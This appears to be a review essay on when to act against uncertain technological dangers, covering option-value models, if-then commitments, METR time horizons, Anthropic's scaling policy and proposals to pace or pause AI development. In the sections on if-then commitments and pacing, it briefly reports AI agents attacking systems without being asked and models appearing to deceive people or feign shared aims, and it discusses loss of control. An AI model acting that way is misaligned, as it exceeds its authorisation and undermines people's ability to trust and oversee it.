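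Suppose that a period of research would show for certain whether the technology is dangerous. If the government holds the technology back for that period, it gives up the first 6 units. There is then a 90% chance that it learns the technology is safe and gains the second 6 units. Otherwise, it bans the technology and loses nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. The chance to decide later raises the value of the best choice from 2 to 5.4, and the difference of 3.4 is the option value.

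If the danger can be discovered only by using the technology, waiting achieves nothing. The government would face the same 10 percent chance of harm in the second period with only 6 units left to gain, so it would never allow the technology, and holding it back would be worth 0. A trial at one-tenth of full scale would yield 0.6 units in the first period and carry a 10 percent chance of losing 10, an average loss of 1 unit. If the trial reliably showed whether the technology was dangerous, the government could then expect 5.4 units from the second period, making the trial worth 5.0 in total.

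| | Waiting reveals the danger | Only use reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Allow at once | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back for one period | 5.4 | 0 |
| Try at one-tenth scale first | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Whether it is better to learn first depends on how likely the danger is. If the chance were 1 percent instead of 10, allowing the technology at once would be worth 11 and waiting only 5.94. The two options are worth the same at about 6.4 percent, and below that the first period's benefits are worth more than the information.

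The trial also has to be informative. If it would miss a real danger half the time, and the government expanded use after every trial that showed no harm, the trial would be worth only 0.8, less than the 2 from allowing the technology at once. And a smaller trial has to risk a smaller loss. That is a reasonable assumption for a drug given to a few hundred volunteers, but a pathogen that escapes from one small laboratory can cause a pandemic. If a trial of any size could cause the whole loss of 100, the trial in the example would be worth −4, worse than both allowing the technology at once and leaving it alone, which is worth 0.

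### When both choices are irreversible

De Lara's *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2018) traces the general form of this reasoning to papers on irreversible environmental damage published in 1974 by the economists Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should take fewer irreversible steps now than someone who expects to learn nothing. This is known as the irreversibility effect. For example, a government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. In the simplest models, where the benefits of each period add up, the prospect of learning changes the first step only if that step limits later choices.

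The irreversibility effect only partly supports waiting. It favours holding back a technology that people could not withdraw, such as an open-weight AI model, but gives no reason to delay a temporary safeguard that a government can easily cancel.

Precautions can be irreversible too. De Lara cites later work by Kolstad, Pindyck, and Fisher and Narain on the sunk costs of protecting the environment. A government that has replaced its coal plants cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. In the example above, waiting is worth 5.4 only if the technology will still be available in the second period. If its developers might go out of business and their knowledge might be lost, the value of waiting falls in proportion to the chance of that happening. Once that chance exceeds about 63 percent, allowing the technology at once is better. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason against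 precaution as well as for it, but the two reasons are not always equally strong, because a lost industry can usually be rebuilt at some cost, whereas extinction would end every later choice.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied harm that builds up gradually, like the warming from greenhouse gases, where people can still adjust their emissions later. The prospect of better information then has two opposite effects on what they should do today. People who will be able to adjust to the news can expect to be better off, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their later choices will vary more with the news, and prudent people set more aside for a variable future. The second effect is at least as strong as the first if prudence is at least twice as large as risk aversion. With v for the utility of later consumption, and primes for its successive derivatives, the condition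 is

−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side measures prudence, or how strongly an uncertain future makes someone save. The fraction in brackets on the right measures risk aversion, or how much someone would give up to avoid a gamble. In the family of utility functions they used, prudence is (1 + γ)/γ times risk aversion, so the condition holds if γ is between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, someone with γ = 1 values a doubling of income equally whether rich or poor. Economists often assume higher values of γ, and then the prospect of better information justifies somewhat higher emissions today. De Lara finds that only a restricted class of preferences makes people more cautious whatever kind of information they expect. So expecting to know more later does not by itself settle how much to do now.

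### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Two economic models of AI lead to nearly opposite advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer lasting damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, and society learns this equally fast no matter how many sectors have switched.

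A sector should switch to a new technology when the gain from switching now exceeds the expected harm. The expected harm is the chance that a disaster arrives now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the lasting loss. In one numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous at the start, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology very slowly at first and speed up once a disaster has become unlikely.

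Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 percent. By the formula, a new technology growing by 3.8 percent should have reached only about 30 percent of sectors after 40 years, compared with 78 percent for one growing by 2.6 percent.

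Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. The harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so a disaster with a faster-growing technology does more damage. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. According to the summary of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the result holds if the damages are large. The dates deserve little confidence because the 20 percent came from doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI.

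They also find that companies adopt the new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. Suitable taxes could in theory correct this. If taxes cannot differ between sectors, a government can instead keep the most dangerous sectors closed to the technology until a set date.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing, in which people can discover that a technology is dangerous only by using it, and more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology yields 6 units per period and has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 80 units of harm in each period of use. Without learning, nobody should adopt it, because it loses 2 units per period on average. But if a period of full use reveals any danger and people can then stop, the average result is a loss of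 2 units in the first period and a gain of 5.4 in the second. Even someone pessimistic about the technology should then adopt it immediately.

Gans compares both ways of learning with a world in which nobody can learn. In his table, an optimist thinks the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and a pessimist thinks the opposite.

| | People can stop using the technology | People cannot stop using it |
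|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Unlike the earlier example, Gans's model gives little support to small trials when people can stop using the technology. A trial at one-tenth scale would reveal a real danger only one time in ten, while full adoption would reveal far more. If the trial showed no signs of harm, a 10 percent chance of danger would fall only to about 9 percent, which would rarely be enough to change a decision. So the choice between a small trial and a full launch depends on whether a few users are enough to reveal the danger. A few testers will notice if a model gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, but a laboratory may never show harm that comes from millions of people changing their behaviour. Gans gives the example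 of a social media algorithm whose early effects look harmless.

Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which societies have met before and could recover from. His argument for faster adoption does not extend to a technology that might kill everyone, because nobody would survive to use the lesson. It could still apply if ordinary use produced small failures that warned of large ones, as Wildavsky also hoped. The argument probably applies to AI only in part. Tests before release are unreliable, so some faults will appear only afterwards, but years of ordinary use may reveal little about how a much more capable model would behave.

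Neither model fits catastrophic risk very well in this respect. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use may in practice either teach society more or increase the risk. They suggest studying experiments in which a few sectors adopt the technology first. This is a sensible compromise where the harm would stay within those sectors, and it keeps some of the benefit of both ways of learning.

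### A disaster that may already be on its way

In both models, a period without a disaster is good news, but how good depends on how long the disaster would take to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a danger that people trigger by crossing an unknown threshold but notice only after a delay. For example, Greenland's ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which its collapse becomes unavoidable, and nobody would know for years.

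They call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened, the "legacy of the past". It is a measure of what people should believe, and does not mean the damage already done. Suppose there was a chance a that a single past step crossed the threshold, and that a triggered disaster takes m years on average to arrive, with the same chance of arriving each year. After t years without a disaster, the legacy is

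π = a·e^(−t/m) / (1 − a + a·e^(−t/m))

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a step already taken will cause a catastrophe after some delay. If the average delay is two years, ten years without a catastrophe reduce that chance to about 0.2 percent. If the average delay is 50 years, the chance falls only to 17 percent, so the same ten years are almost no evidence of safety. A developer who releases a new model every few months may therefore take several more steps before the effects of the first have had time to appear. Pausing can let people learn about the steps they have already taken, even if they learn nothing about the next one.

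A high legacy can justify either more caution or less, and Liski and Salanié explain the difference with a balance between two costs of going further. Let G be the gain from a small further step, s the chance that it crosses the threshold, D the damage from the catastrophe, and D′ the extra damage if the catastrophe finds people one step further out. The number k, which is below 1, allows for the delay. In the case where it is best to keep going for a time and then stop, the stopping point satisfies

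G = k[(1 − π)sD + πD′]

If the disaster has not yet been triggered, the main worry is sD, the risk of setting it off. If it has been triggered, only D′ matters. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, a skater who would be safer falling in near the shore should turn back. If falling in would be equally bad everywhere, turning back achieves nothing, and the skater may as well carry on while the ice holds.

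Their simulations of a pandemic show both responses. The catastrophe is a collapse of the health system, which happens when infections exceed an unknown level. A planner who cares most about the economy tolerates more infections if a collapse is probably coming anyway. One who cares most about saving lives imposes a lockdown, because a collapse does less harm when fewer people are infected. This lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher. If the collapse does not come, the planner gradually lifts the restrictions and lets infections return to their original level.

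The fatalistic response is best only when cutting back would do little to limit the damage. This is rarely true of the catastrophes people worry about most, because stockpiled vaccines or stored food could reduce the harm even after the cause is beyond control. Anyone who argues that it is too late to hold back a technology also has to show that going further would not make the eventual disaster much worse.

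## The case for preparing now and acting at agreed warning signs

A decision-maker who is unsure about an expensive measure can prepare for it now and agree in advance on the observation that would justify going ahead. Supporters of this approach want to avoid both paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary and starting from nothing when the evidence arrives.

Much of the preparation is slow. In *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours responds to the objection that it is too early to work on technologies that do not exist yet. It accepts that an hour of work is probably worth more close to a critical moment, and that hardly anyone in the 1920s could have influenced nuclear weapons policy directly. But people then could have trained experts, improved relations between countries and built organisations able to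 act quickly, which can take decades. If a government learned in 2050 that smarter-than-human AI was less than five years away, it would be too late to begin this work. The argument is strongest for preparation that helps against many dangers, such as training experts, and weaker for preparation that helps against only one, such as stockpiling a vaccine for a single virus.

### London's flood defences

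Besides preparation, the approach needs an indicator to watch, a threshold for acting, a planned response and someone with the authority to order it. It also needs an estimate of how long the response will take, because a threshold is useless if it leaves too little time to respond. Flood planners in London have used all of these for more than a decade.

In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan with its partners for tidal flooding in the Thames estuary up to 2100. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the plan uses a method that the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) calls adaptive pathways: several possible sequences of measures and a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, every five years planners check indicators including the condition of the defences,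 the number of homes and the projected rise in sea level, and every ten years they revise the plan.

The biggest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that protects London from tidal surges. The Environment Agency could upgrade it, build a new barrier at one of two sites downstream, or set aside land to store floodwater. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* keeps all these options open until 2040. The chosen option has to be working by 2070, which leaves 30 years for planning, approval and construction.

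The original deadline for that decision was 2050, and the agency brought it forward to leave enough time. It made a similar correction downstream of the barrier, where higher defences are due by 2040. The agency had expected the planning to take 5 years and now expects 10 to 15, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035, and even those dates allow no time for construction. The planners had underestimated how long they would need to respond, but they found out early enough to adjust because they review the plan regularly and the deadlines were decades away. They also depend on others to act, since the Environment Agency owns only 12 percent of the estuary's flood defences.

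Flooding suits this method unusually well because the sea rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and London would survive a flood and learn from it. AI developers cannot count on any of these advantages.

### If-then commitments for AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains how it applies to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire.

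In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide someone through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model would have to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably prevented even a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model's weights, or trained parameters, securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. Karnofsky hopes that both people who expect the danger soon and people who never expect it could accept this. The second group would expect the policy to require little more than testing.

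Nobody can test the tripwire directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to make and release a weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests consist of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering them is easier than advising a real attacker, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show that a model is near the tripwire.

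By 2024 three leading companies had published frameworks of this kind. Under its framework, OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" risk after safeguards or further develop one rated "critical". Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. Anthropic modeled its framework on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" before the dangerous level, but in 2024 the company reported that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its methods.

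### How response time sets the threshold

The size of the buffer depends on how fast the capability grows while people respond. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would.

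Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If a response takes 12 months, there is time for 3.3 doublings, and the horizon grows about tenfold before the measure takes effect. The trigger therefore has to sit at a tenth of the dangerous level. In general, with D for the dangerous level, R for the response time and d for the doubling time, the trigger T is

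T = D × 2^(−R/d)

Suppose, for illustration, that a horizon of 200 hours would be dangerous. If the response takes 12 months, the trigger is 20 hours, which today's best models have already passed. If developers had built and tested the safeguards in advance and needed only three months to bring them in, the trigger could be about 110 hours. Preparation lets people wait longer for evidence before bringing in burdensome safeguards, which reduces false alarms.

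Infrequent testing has the opposite effect. In 2024 Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six. A model that crosses the trigger just after one test could go unnoticed until the next, so the total delay in the example could be 18 months. Capability would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase, so the trigger falls to about 6 hours.

The margin also depends on the growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate during a response.

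| Response time | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 13 times | 48 times | 102 times |

A company that relied on the long-run rate in January would have set its trigger at 55 hours. At the current rate, models would go from 55 hours to 200 in less than seven months, so the company's response would arrive five months late.

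This assumes that danger rises with the horizon, and nobody has established what horizon would be dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are little evidence of whether a model could advise someone making a weapon. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple may not be equally difficult each time, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold figure is more useful as a warning about slow responses than for setting a precise trigger.

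### When the sign comes too late or never

Some disasters may give no warning. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what happens when many financial firms rely on AI agents, systems that take actions such as making payments. They compare runtime measures, which monitor the agents and intervene while they operate, with structural measures taken beforehand. They prove that the chance of an irreversible event eventually happening depends only on its hazard rate and is the same under every runtime policy.

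At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, for example, the event would have a 39 percent chance of happening within 50 years. Monitoring would not change that, but a structural measure that halved the rate would cut the chance to 22 percent. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a structural measure, limiting how many firms depend on the same underlying model.

The proof relies on an assumption called commit-exogeneity, which places the irreversible step outside the control of whoever is monitoring. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. A bank that reads its payment log every minute will find a disastrous payment only after the money has gone. If it holds large payments until a person approves them, it can stop the payment, and the assumption no longer applies. The result is therefore about events that nobody can foresee or intercept, and it does not show how many catastrophes are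 like that.

Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that the trigger is a capability, which may appear well before any harm. If a test shows that a model could help make a weapon and the developer withholds it, the developer has lowered the hazard rate itself, which is what Nagaraj and Lee call for. This reply holds only if the capability grows gradually, the tests detect it, and the model poses no danger before release, including during training. Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never rule out a tripwire capability completely, because a model that fails a test might pass with different prompts, better tools or more training.

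Karnofsky also admits that the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, which would therefore have no trigger. The reply is that a single safeguard can cover several dangers. Strong security for model weights, for instance, would help whatever a thief planned to do with them. But where no warning sign is likely, waiting for one means in practice not acting, so the choice has to be made by the simple cost-loss rule again.

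### When people dispute the measurement

People may also be unable to agree that a warning sign has appeared, even after it has. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. At the current rate, models take about 13 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. By May METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer tasks.

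The gap between different measures is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with data from real work inside OpenAI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that is a gap of two years. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR expects lower scores on messier work. Its November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

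Even a precisely worded threshold can be impossible to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is that AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its main estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate uses a different baseline from the threshold and is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent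 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Defenders can answer that the growth rate is much less disputed than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A cautious planner could allow for this by lowering a 20-hour trigger to about 9 hours, though this would cause more false alarms.

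Developers can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever they cannot show that it hasn't. Anthropic did this for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous capabilities, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests were not enough to show that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway. This is a sensible policy when the safeguards are not too burdensome, but Anthropic found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

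### When keeping the commitment becomes costly

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of public but nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call Version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same structure.

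Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for its most capable future models. It cites a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

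The record so far is what a sceptic would expect. Anthropic met its commitment in May 2025, when the required safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and loosened its policy before reaching the levels where they might have been very expensive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company could revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in 2024, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic has also stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. These are fair points, but they mean that the response depends on competitors and on the company's later judgement as well as on the danger, so other people cannot rely on it as they could on a binding trigger.

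Some critics think developers have already ignored the warning signs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share their aims. It argues that models have now done all of these things or come close, so companies should pause. Developers fail this test too easily because its triggers were written after the events, and researchers may have learned since 2020 that some of those signs are less alarming than they seemed. The exercise still shows why a trigger should be put in writing before anyone knows what they would have to give up to keep to it.

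Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to restrain companies for long, and wanted regulators to take over once the methods had matured. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, though this is much weaker than requiring them to stop. Binding laws also take time. If legislators waited for the trigger and then needed three years to pass and enforce a law, METR's measure would grow about a thousandfold in the meantime. To have the law in force before a danger that arises at 200 hours, they would have to set the trigger at about 12 minutes, which models had passed by early 2025. Legislators would therefore have to pass a law specifying both the trigger and the response while the danger was still in doubt.

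## The case for slowing a technology to buy time

The faster a technology improves, the earlier people have to start preparing for its dangers. In the example above, a 12-month response had to begin when AI's time horizon reached 20 hours. If the horizon took twice as long to double, the response could begin at 63 hours.

Pacing limits how fast a technology advances so that protective work can keep up, while a pause stops its development temporarily. Both delay the technology's benefits, so the work done in the extra time has to justify the delay. Both also achieve little if a competitor uses that time to take the lead.

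### What people would do with the time

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories continued. The signatories wanted developers to build such systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development now, but he thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can do both, and researchers can learn a great deal from them about how to build AI well and how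 it goes wrong. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment, which means making models pursue the goals that people intend.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI has done much more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

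His argument about 2023 is convincing for research that needs capable models to study, but less so for laws and institutions. If a government needs three years to pass and enforce a law, that doesn't change with what AI can do at the time. Six months gained in 2023 would have been worth about as much to legislators as six months gained now, unless developers later made up the lost ground. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also call the letter premature. They point out that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. They acknowledge that they are judging with hindsight, which the signatories did not have.

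### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law on the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed its next model. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

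Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. This stops a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a law might work. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only during long tasks or among many agents. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. A ban on training the next version would encourage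 companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and new research methods would pile up until the ban ended.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the argument is that releasing a powerful model is risky, but much less so than letting it help build its successor. A company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should therefore not use it to build the next one. This rule would be far stricter at present because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so the clock would not start for those models.

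### How much time these measures buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate uses a model of how AI speeds up AI research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but Anthropic loses little progress because its research continues during the delay.

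A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The estimates differ partly because they are for different milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
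| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
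| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and describes this as generous. The waits add so little time because researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. The waits still delay superintelligence by more than their own length, because researchers have slightly weaker help in developing every later model.

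Neither wait produces a delay close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait produces 2.1. Even if that ratio fell no further for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days.

All these figures depend heavily on the model behind them. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a version in which AI is slower to learn which research results will matter in real use. In that version, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 rather than June 2027. Since one assumption can move the date by 20 months, a difference of a few days deserves little trust. A much safer conclusion is that delaying one training run while research continues does less than a rule that applies to every model.

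### The case for stopping altogether

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

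The group is in a hurry because of its own forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

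Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the safety claim without arguing for it. Much of the disagreement depends on that claim. If making AI safe takes an extra year or two of work, the American lead might cover most of that time. If it takes ten years, only an agreement with China could provide enough time.

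In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver ought to stop, since slowing to 85 hardly helps. If AI passes beyond human control after six more generations, and all progress stops during a 14-day wait for each one, he calculates that the waits would buy 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate only 37 days because their model assumes that research continues during the waits.

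Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever others do. If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would probably reach the same point a few months later, which is a short delay but still longer than 37 days. But Anthropic would give up much of its influence over how its competitors build AI. Amodei counts on that influence because he thinks other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and that this works best when Anthropic leads. The case for stopping alone depends on whether a few months' delay would reduce the risk more than this influence does.

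### Danger from time and danger from progress

Slowing down can also increase the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses Bostrom's distinction between state hazard, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, and step hazard, which comes with each advance. A climber faces some danger on each day spent high on a mountain and some on each stretch climbed. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar comparison to a heart patient, who can live with a small daily risk or accept a larger one in surgery.

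Let h be the state hazard per month, T the number of months a development takes, and K the step hazard of all its advances added together. If protection does not improve, the cumulative hazard is

H = hT + K

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose that the state hazard is 1 percent a month, the steps add 0.1 in total and the development takes 10 months. Then H is 0.2 and the probability is 18 percent. If developers take 20 months over the same advances, H rises to 0.3 and the probability to 26 percent. Safety research would have to cut the hazard by more than a third throughout the period before going slower reduced the risk. If it halved the hazard, the probability would fall to 14 percent.

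The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan draws on, also distinguish the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in training new models has little reason to fear going slowly. But if the main danger is models already in use, the extra months are harder to justify.

### When extra time is worth most

Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI, with three quarters of that risk in the last three months. These figures are judgements, and other estimates are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

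Suppose that a laboratory pauses for a short time and then continues exactly as it would have done. The value of each month, measured in cumulative hazard avoided, is

v = mA − w

Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model already in use. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces total hazard by about 0.117. The value of a pause falls as development continues and becomes negative after about 16 months, because by then the model in use is dangerous and little later hazard remains for research to reduce.

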